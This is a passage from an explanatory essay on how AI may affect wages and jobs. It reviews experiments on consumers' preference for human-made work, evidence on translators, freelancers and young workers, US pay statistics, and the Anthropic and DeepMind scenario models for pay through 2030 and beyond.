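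Across the studies, players who didn't know where the games came from would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games. Players who did know would pay 6.0 cents more, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Telling players that their money would go to the human designer made no difference.

This suggests that a "designed by humans" label wouldn't help sell games. It is little evidence about nurses or teachers, though, because playing a computer game for a minute involves no contact with its designer. AI also wrote the code for every game, so players were choosing between AI working alone and AI directed by a person.

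Music gives a different result. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, found in an experiment that listeners liked AI-generated songs more than human-made ones, but became less willing to pay for them when they learned that AI had made them. Pop listeners accounted for most of the effect. In an earlier experiment with electronic dance music, labelling songs as AI-generated hadn't lowered people's ratings. The article doesn't report sample sizes or how much less people would pay.

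Imas's own experiments suggest that rarity matters a lot. He and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent, but an AI-made one by only 21 per cent. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its appeal. That favours services such as nursing over books and films, because an hour of a nurse's time can't be copied.

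But another of his experiments, with Kristof Madarasz, supports Trammell's argument. People were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group of others couldn't have it. If people mainly want what others can't have, a rare machine or a private beach might satisfy them as well as a handmade suit.

There is less evidence from real markets. Imas points to Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per café. It also brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats, so we can't tell how much the baristas themselves mattered to customers. Chess is a cleaner example. Computers have beaten the best human players for decades, yet people still spend more to watch humans play than to watch computers.

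Some people, however, already use chatbots for companionship or therapy, so at least some of the value they get doesn't depend on having a human there. Their choice doesn't show what they would do if a chatbot and a person were the same price, because chatbots are cheap and available at any hour, and many users may be unable to afford a therapist.

### Can compute make up for the missing person?

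Restrepo thinks AI can replace people even in work valued for its human touch, and gives the example of a tireless AI therapist. He asks whether anyone would turn down far better AI treatment for a sick child because it lacked that touch.

Whether this works depends on how much the patient values each thing. The most a human therapist can charge is

price of AI session + value of human presence − value of AI's extra quality.

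If an AI session costs $10, and the patient values a human presence at $80 and the AI's better treatment at $30, the therapist can charge up to $60. If AI improves until its better treatment is worth $100, that maximum falls to minus $10, so the patient would turn down the human therapist even for free, as in Trammell's taxi example. In the game experiment, knowing that a person had designed the game was worth at most about a cent, while the AI's better design was worth nearly seven cents.

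Restrepo's argument is strongest when customers mainly want a result, as when parents want a sick child to get well. It is much weaker when customers want a person to do the work, as in a football match or a grandmother's weekly visit from someone who knows her. Extra compute improves the treatment or the conversation, but it doesn't turn the machine into a person. If some buyers won't accept any substitute, Restrepo's assumption that a finite amount of compute can replace every kind of work is false for those buyers, and the limit on pay that follows from it doesn't hold for the work they buy.

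Preferences could change. Imas has often heard that people will see AI therapists as better once they get used to them. He suspects that evolution will instead favour a preference for human company, because people who have it are more likely to find a partner and have children. Even if he is right, that would take many generations.

### How many jobs, and how well paid?

Imas says that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, or almost a third of US payroll jobs. That figure overstates the amount of relational work, since few guests care whether a person cleaned their hotel room. He told Patel that nobody has the data to say which jobs are relational. Researchers would have to ask customers how much more they would pay for a human to do each task.

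Services could offer much more human attention than they do now. Cutting school classes from 24 children to six would take four times as many teachers, or roughly 10 million more in the United States. But customers' time limits how much attention they can use. If 160 million Americans each provided one-to-one services for 34 hours a week, the country's 340 million inhabitants would each have to receive about 16 hours a week on average. Small children and frail old people could use far more than that, but most other adults would probably find it exhausting. Handmade goods take less of the customer's time, but Trammell notes that a house has room for only so much furniture.

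A preference for human workers doesn't lead to high wages if plenty of people can do the job. Families and governments already insist on people for most care work, and it still pays badly. Alliance Manchester Business School puts median hourly pay in Britain at around £11 for elder care and £10 for early childhood education and care, compared with £14.72 for all workers.

Russell blames the low pay in care work on how little we know about caring for people well. A speaker at the event covered in Stanford HAI's *As AI Shifts Jobs, How Do We Prepare the Workforce?* says society has always undervalued the work, much of which black, brown and immigrant women do. She says one in four American jobs is a care job, and most of these are "poverty jobs". If she is right, better methods of care alone won't raise pay much. Displaced office workers looking for care jobs would push it down further.

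A generous income from capital or the state could instead push wages up. People who didn't need a wage would take a night shift in a care home only if they liked the work or it paid well, so employers would have to offer more. Care workers' pay might then depend more on how governments share out the income from AI than on how much customers prefer human workers.

Pay could also be very unequal. Trammell warns that labour's share of income might hold up only because of a few top entertainers. If one worker in a hundred were a star, and the stars together took half of all pay in the twentyfold economy, the others would earn about 16 per cent less than today's average. Recordings and broadcasts make such concentration easy, because one singer can reach a billion listeners. A nurse can look after only a few patients at a time, so pay in nursing would probably be more equal, and no nurse would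 get rich.

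## What has AI done to wages and jobs so far?

If cheap AI labour pushes pay down, pay should fall first in occupations where AI already does much of the work. Translation is probably the best test. Google launched Translate in 2006 and released it as a phone app in 2010, so human translators have competed with a free substitute for well over a decade.

### Translators

Llanos-Paredes and Frey, two Oxford researchers, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010 and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. Frey estimates that the country gained about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than it otherwise would have.

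According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, American translators' pay also began to fall relative to the national average around 2010, when growth in their numbers stalled. Their share of all US employment is now almost 20 per cent below its peak, and their typical wage is consistently below the average for the whole economy for the first time. The decline is serious, but their pay is still far above the price of Google Translate.

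Those figures cover employees, but freelancers told the newspaper about much steeper cuts. Many agencies now run a text through a machine and pay a freelancer only to correct the result. One big subtitling agency cut its rate from $5 per minute of video to $1.50, and agencies handling legal and financial texts cut their rates per word by about half.

Hourly pay may have fallen by less than these rates. Suppose a minute of video takes 10 minutes to translate from scratch and 5 minutes to correct. The subtitler's hourly pay then drops from $30 to $18, or by 40 per cent rather than 70. But some translators say careful correction is harder than translating. If so, their hourly pay falls further. Many experienced translators refuse the work, and less skilled ones replace them.

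Some companies have started using AI's work without having anyone check it. These companies will pay a person no more than the AI costs for work of the same quality.

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, compared freelancers on a large online platform in fields that ChatGPT affected with similar freelancers in other fields, from May 2022 to October 2023. They found that after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, translators did 9.0 per cent fewer jobs and earned 29.7 per cent less. The average job therefore brought in roughly a quarter less, either because rates fell or because jobs got smaller. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that translators on such platforms lost earnings without significant changes in prices, which suggests that their earnings fell mainly because they had less work.

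### Writing, programming and customer support

Other freelancers also lost work when AI could replace them. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted job postings into 116 groups by skill and classified AI as a substitute for each group, a complement to it, or neither. Demand for substitutable skills, such as writing and translation, fell 20 to 50 per cent below its earlier trend, and jobs lasting one to three weeks fell most. Demand for the other skills grew. According to CSH's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, the data covered over 3 million postings from about a year on either side of ChatGPT's launch, and postings for writing "About Us" pages for companies fell by half.

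In a separate study of 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023, demand for jobs that were easy to automate fell by 21 per cent relative to demand for manual work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*.

Both studies counted postings rather than pay.

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to measuring how workers compete on pay. It uses contracts from Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, to test how well a worker's profile and hourly rate predicted demand from clients before and after ChatGPT's launch. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, skills and experience came to matter less and price came to matter more. One possible reason is that clients who think AI makes all writers about equally good will tend to hire the cheapest.

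Programmers did better at first. Web developers on the platform that Qiao and colleagues studied did 6.4 per cent more jobs after ChatGPT's launch, and their earnings rose. The *Financial Times* suggests that AI took over typing out code, which is the routine part of programming, but took over the most skilled part of translation. However, the platform data stop in October 2023, and AI has since become far better at programming. Qiao and colleagues argue that AI helps workers up to an inflection point and replaces them beyond it.

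Brynjolfsson described a steady decline in the hiring of software engineers and call-centre staff, according to SIEPR's *AI's on the job* (2026), a report on a Stanford economics conference. There is less evidence about call-centre pay.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Freelance markets react quickly because each job is a new contract. Employers rarely cut an existing employee's salary, but they can stop hiring.

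Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, a payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers each month. They divide occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups, compared with a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

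Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI has fallen because firms are hiring fewer of them, not because more are leaving or being dismissed. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. In occupations where they mostly use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay trends between jobs more and less exposed to AI, and no obvious link between exposure and starting pay for young recruits. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, whatever their age. The data leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many of these jobs.

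Salaries can also hold steady while people who weren't hired lose income. Suppose 100 graduates would each have earned $60,000 in exposed jobs, but 19 of them now take other work at $40,000. The group's average pay falls by about 6 per cent, to $56,200, even though neither job's salary has changed. Measuring this loss would require following people from one occupation to another.

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reported in the summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they saw no economy-wide job displacement associated with AI. Employment in their sample rose by about 6 per cent overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. This growth is compatible with the gap among young workers because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Even if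 AI caused the whole gap, it would amount to about 1 per cent of the jobs in the sample.

### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, remote work may have made firms less willing to train beginners, and the pandemic disrupted young people's education. The table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, after allowing for each of these.

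| What the comparison allows for | Shortfall in the most exposed jobs, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the shortfall, but education might explain half. With all three factors included, chance could account for what remains. It isn't clear that education belongs in the comparison, though, because if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university, adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's own effect.

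The timing is also ambiguous. Young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI boomed early in the pandemic and was already falling relative to other jobs before ChatGPT. A return to normal would explain the fall up to late 2022, when employment in these jobs was roughly back to where it had been before the pandemic, but not why the fall continued for more than three years afterwards.

The most serious doubt comes from national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the shortfall was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey estimate's margin of error included zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. According to the ADP study, the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and part of it comes from changes to how the survey weights its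 answers. Government administrative data do show a similar pattern by age and industry. A real national gap seems likely, but it may be much smaller than 19 per cent.

Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, pointed out at the Stanford conference that unemployment was rising more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI than elsewhere. That is evidence against large-scale layoffs, but weaker evidence about beginners, because official figures classify unemployed people by their last job, so the figures for each occupation exclude graduates who have never worked.

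### What the national figures show

Average real hourly pay in the United States has risen slightly since ChatGPT's launch. In 1982–84 dollars, it rose 2.5 per cent, from $10.99 in November 2022 (YCharts, *US Real Average Hourly Earnings*) to $11.26 in October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Real Earnings*, 2026). Measured from December 2021, before inflation had reduced real pay further, the rise is only 0.7 per cent.

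Pay rose by 3.2 per cent in the year to September 2026, while prices rose by 3.7 per cent. But the yearly change in real pay had gone from a rise of 1.2 per cent in February to a fall of 0.8 per cent in May (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), and AI is unlikely to explain so large a swing in three months.

A broader measure, which includes employers' contributions to benefits, rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Averages like these can also rise without anyone getting a raise, for example when firms stop hiring low-paid beginners.

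The US job market is weak but hasn't collapsed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent, but only because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. Some analysts saw this as a sign of trouble, while one called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. Early monthly job counts are also unreliable. In early November the Bureau of Labor Statistics put September's job growth at 60,000, and a month later it cut the figure to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

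The labour share looks worse for workers. It was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But it was already falling long before ChatGPT, and revisions can be as large as the latest changes. Hiring Lab (2026) reported a first estimate of 54.1 per cent for early 2026, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics later cut to 53.7.

Economists also disagree about how to measure the labour share. The 53 per cent figure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of GDP, and leaves out government and non-profit organisations. It also depends on how statisticians treat the self-employed. If a shopkeeper makes $80,000, statisticians have to decide how much of that is pay for her work and how much is profit from her shop.

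Another disagreement is about whether to subtract the cost of replacing worn-out equipment before calculating workers' share of output. Suppose output is 100, workers receive 53, and replacing equipment costs 17. Workers get 53 per cent of output but 64 per cent of the 83 left after replacement. The choice matters more as companies buy AI chips that soon become obsolete. If replacement costs rose to 20, workers' share of what was left would rise to 66 per cent without anyone being paid more.

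### What would tell the two views apart?

Steady wages today are weak evidence against Russell, because partial automation can raise pay even if full automation would later drive it toward zero. Suppose someone thinks Russell and his critics are equally likely to be right about AGI, and that steady wages in 2026 were 80 per cent likely if Russell is right and 90 per cent likely if his critics are. Seeing steady wages should then lower that person's confidence in Russell only from 50 to 47 per cent.

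Falling pay for translators is weak evidence for Russell for a similar reason. His critics also expect some occupations to suffer, as handloom weavers did when they lost their living, even though average pay later rose many times over. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* likewise concludes that the data fit either an ordinary transition or the early stages of something much more disruptive.

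Economic data can't yet settle whether AGI would drive wages toward zero. Output per hour grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its average since 1947. If productivity grew by 6 per cent a year for several years while real pay fell in most occupations, it would be hard to maintain that abundance protects wages. Russell's argument would be hard to defend if ordinary people's real pay kept rising after AI had taken over nearly all the tasks in most occupations, with computing power to spare.

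Researchers could gather some useful evidence earlier. Russell's argument depends on machines doing the new work as well as the old, so when companies create new kinds of jobs, they could track whether people or machines do them. They could also check whether displaced translators and call-centre staff regain their old pay in other jobs. For work that AI does without a human checking it, they could test whether people's pay falls as AI gets cheaper.

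Rising average pay would be less informative than any of these. In Korinek and Suh's model, pay can peak when machines already do 97 per cent of tasks, so the share of tasks that still need people may give an earlier warning than wages.

Pay in care work is also worth watching. It should rise as AI spreads if demand for human carers grows faster than the supply of displaced workers, and fall if it doesn't.

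## What do forecasts say about pay in the next few years?

Today's wage figures can't settle the argument, so economists have tried to estimate pay in 2030 under different assumptions about AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, models the American economy up to that year.

In the model, 62 per cent of workers are in cognitive occupations, which include teaching and nursing as well as management, sales and office work. Everyone else, from builders to cleaners, does work that AI can't do. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, output rises and firms need fewer cognitive workers. Those who lose their jobs look for new ones, mostly in non-cognitive occupations, and this takes time because a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician.

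The pay figures in the table compare each scenario with what the same workers would earn in 2030 without AI.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of this that AI does without a worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output growth in the year to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
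| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Pay, cognitive workers | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay, other workers | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Average pay | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |

Without AI, real pay in the model grows by 1.67 per cent a year, so someone earning $20 an hour in mid-2026 would earn about $21.20 at the start of 2030. In the extreme scenario, a cognitive worker who started on $20 would earn about $18.80 and a worker in the other group about $28.30. Both wages are far above the $8 poverty line assumed earlier. In the substantial scenario, cognitive workers' pay still rises, but slightly less than it would without AI.

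Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. Their co-author Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, stressed in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios are "not predetermined". All three start from an estimate that AI was involved in about 1.4 per cent of tasks in mid-2026. That share would have to roughly triple by 2030 for the modest scenario and grow 21-fold for the extreme one. Since the scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, we can't tell from current wage data which one we are in.

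### Why average pay can rise while labour's share falls

In the extreme scenario, the economy is about a third larger than it would have been without AI, and workers receive 45 per cent of it. Total labour income is only 0.5 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81 per cent higher. Average pay rises by 9.7 per cent only because the average excludes the unemployed, so nearly the same total is divided among fewer people.

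The gains from AI would be large enough to compensate those who lose out. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' total income at what it would have been without AI.

Workers' share of the gain depends on how easily the economy can add machines. In the substantial scenario, AI cuts the cost of the tasks it does by about 36 per cent. If firms could rent as many machines as they wanted at the old price, competition would pass the whole saving on to workers, and average pay would rise by about 5.5 per cent. But investors want a higher return before they build data centres fast enough to meet that demand, so the rental price of machines rises by 4.6 per cent. Because capital receives 40 per cent of income and labour 60 per cent, each 1 per cent rise in the rental price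 lowers wages by about two-thirds of 1 per cent. Average pay therefore rises by about 2 per cent.

| Extra capital supplied when its rental price rises by 1% | Average pay, substantial | Average pay, extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3% (used in the scenarios) | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% |

Whether average pay rises or falls depends on a number that nobody has measured for AI. The paper acknowledges that 3 per cent is more than past saving would suggest for a five-year period, but uses it because companies can raise money worldwide for computing capacity and build it in a year or two.

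The first row seems to contradict Noah Smith, who expects a shortage of compute to protect pay. In his argument, the shortage stops AI from taking the work. Each scenario here fixes in advance how much work AI takes, so a shortage only makes machines more expensive. They would have to become much more expensive before firms gave the work back to people. In the extreme scenario with the tightest supply, the rental price of machines rises by a third, and AI still does a task for about a third less than a worker on average pay.

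AI that saves little money is worse for wages than AI that saves a lot, because workers lose the same tasks either way. In the substantial scenario, the authors' approximate formula implies that average pay rises if the number in the table's first column is above about 1.3. If AI cut costs by 18 per cent instead of 36, that number would have to be above 3.9, so average pay would fall under their assumption of 3. This supports Benjamin Jones's view that workers should hope AI does the tasks it takes over far better than people can.

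### Lower pay or lost jobs?

The 11.5 per cent fall in cognitive pay understates the fall in demand for cognitive workers, because some of them lose their jobs instead of taking lower pay. Korinek and colleagues assume that pay moves halfway each year towards the level at which every cognitive worker who wanted a job could have one. The table shows the extreme scenario with other speeds of adjustment.

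| Share of the gap that closes in a year | Pay, cognitive workers | Pay, other workers | Unemployment, cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, immediately | −42.2% | +70.1% | 2.6% |
| 50% | −11.5% | +33.6% | 17.9% |
| 25% | −2.9% | +25.8% | 21.7% |
| 10% | +2.8% | +21.1% | 24.0% |

The 42 per cent fall is easy to reconstruct. In the model,

cognitive pay = (cognitive tasks left × output ÷ cognitive workers employed)²,

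with everything measured relative to the economy without AI. The square comes from an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, which means that pay has to fall by about 2 per cent before firms employ 1 per cent more people. About 55 per cent of cognitive tasks are left, output is 1.37 times as high, and almost all the workers are still there, at 0.99. That gives 0.76, or 0.58 when squared. Someone who earned $20 in mid-2026 would be down to about $12.

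Nobody knows which row is most realistic. Employers rarely cut the money pay of people who keep their jobs, which suggests the bottom of the table is closer to reality. But displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 per cent less than before. The model leaves out this loss because it assumes that anyone who changes occupation immediately earns as much as the people already in it. It also gives everyone within a group the same wage, so it can't show whether some cognitive workers' pay collapses while others' rises.

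### Why pay might fall first

In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind expect AI's effects to show up in wages before they show up in employment. They argue that the economy will be transformed when AI agents learn to work together well, not simply when each agent becomes more skilled. Most tests compare one AI with one person, but the competitors in a market are organisations.

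Their formal model, *Organizing Intelligence*, separates competence (how good an agent is at the work itself) from coordination (which determines how much a firm gains or loses by growing). A team of people can beat AI that is better than the average person, because the people have different strengths. According to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese press report on the research, the researchers tested 100 people in six fields, including mathematics and economics, and found that a person's score in one field hardly predicted their score in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32 per cent better than random pairs. Copies of an AI don't complement one another like this, and an all-AI firm in the model works best with only about seven copies.

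People can therefore keep their jobs for some time after AI becomes good at them, but they lose bargaining power much sooner. Suppose a software firm brings in $200 an hour with an expert programmer on the team and $60 without one. It would pay the expert up to $140 an hour. Now suppose an AI programmer costs $2 an hour, and the firm would bring in $120 with it instead of the expert. The firm would still choose the expert, but only at a wage of up to $82. If AI improves until the firm would bring in $190 with it, the expert can ask for at most $12. By the time the expert leaves for a job that pays more, most of the fall in pay has already happened.

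新智元 puts the first fall in experts' pay at 30 per cent, without any layoffs, though this figure comes from a model, not from observation. In the model, coordinators end up the best paid, even those who did worst on the tests of individual skills. *Organizing Intelligence* helps explain this by distinguishing two effects on wages. Better technology changes what people are worth in existing firms, and firms then change their size and mix of workers, which can reverse the first effect. A firm that can copy its programmers cheaply may need more people who can organise them. But coordinators lose this advantage too once AI coordinates as well as they do.

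The Anthropic and DeepMind models differ on what happens first mainly because only one gives pay time to adjust fully. The DeepMind model compares equilibria, in which pay has already adjusted. In the Anthropic model, pay adjusts slowly, so firms lay people off in the meantime. Both could be right about different workers, since freelancers' rates adjust faster than employees' salaries. For American employees, the evidence so far fits slow adjustment better, since firms have hired fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI while base pay has hardly changed.

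All three DeepMind authors and several of the Anthropic paper's authors work for companies that sell AI. It isn't obvious which way this would bias them, because a forecast of 15 per cent growth is good publicity but a forecast of 18 per cent unemployment isn't. Readers can change the numbers in the online tool that accompanies Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. They can't change its built-in assumptions, such as that AI can't do physical work.

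### What experts and the public expect

Expert surveys tend to focus on output and jobs, so they mostly provide indirect evidence about pay. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year. The median respondents also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall slightly, about as much as population trends alone would suggest.

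If the labour force grows by a third of a per cent a year, as in the Anthropic model, economic growth of 2.5 per cent would raise output per worker by about 2.2 per cent a year. Average pay would then fall only if labour's share of income shrank faster than output per worker grew, from 60 per cent to below 55 per cent in four years. That is a steeper decline than in Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario. The median forecast is therefore hard to reconcile with a fall in average pay by 2030, though pay could still fall for some groups.

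Metaculus' *What will the labor share of national income (%) be* is directly about the labour share, but only 29 people have made forecasts. The page lists reasons the share could rise or fall. An ageing population could make workers scarce and raise their pay, while narrower access to the best AI could give more power to the companies that have it.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new occupation. The questions did not cover pay. They then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question.

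| Implied result for 2030 | Median | Middle half of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay, compared with no AI | +2.6% | 0% to +13% |
| Pay, cognitive workers | +0.6% | −2% to +7% |
| Pay, other workers | +6.4% | +1% to +22% |
| Labour share | 57.2% | 55% to 59% |

The pay figures depend at least as much on the model as on the respondents. The median answers imply growth of 5.3 per cent in the year to 2030, about twice what the public predicted when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about growth directly. Timing may explain some of the gap, since the surveys were at least five months apart, but many people probably also expect impressive AI without working out what it would do to the economy.

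### What happens after 2030?

Korinek and colleagues end their forecast in 2030 largely because they leave out robots. Even if AI did all the cognitive work in their model, people would still do the other 38 per cent of tasks. Much of the optimistic forecast for pay comes from those tasks, which AGI as defined here would also do.

The paper doesn't take its equations that far, but they can be extended. The table shows real hourly pay for someone who would earn $20 without AI, after everyone who lost a job has found another. AI costs what it would at today's rental price for machines, and the supply of capital responds to the rental price as in the three scenarios.

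| | AI does a task for 45% of what a worker costs | For 20% | For 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all cognitive work but no physical work | $17 | $33 | $46 |
| AI can do all work | $14 | $9 | $6 |

The first column uses the cost saving from the extreme scenario, and the second uses a larger saving that McCrory and a co-author had earlier estimated from conversations with Claude. As AI gets cheaper, pay rises in the first row because people are still needed for physical work and everything else becomes abundant. Pay falls in the second row because people have to compete with AI in every task. If AI can do an hour of work for $2 that a person is paid $20 to do, pay in that row falls to $6 rather than $2, because demand for machines that can do any job nearly triples their rental price.

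Every scenario for 2030 assumes that machines still can't do people's physical work. Pay rises for most workers in these scenarios, but even if that happens, it won't show what will happen to pay once machines can do that work too.
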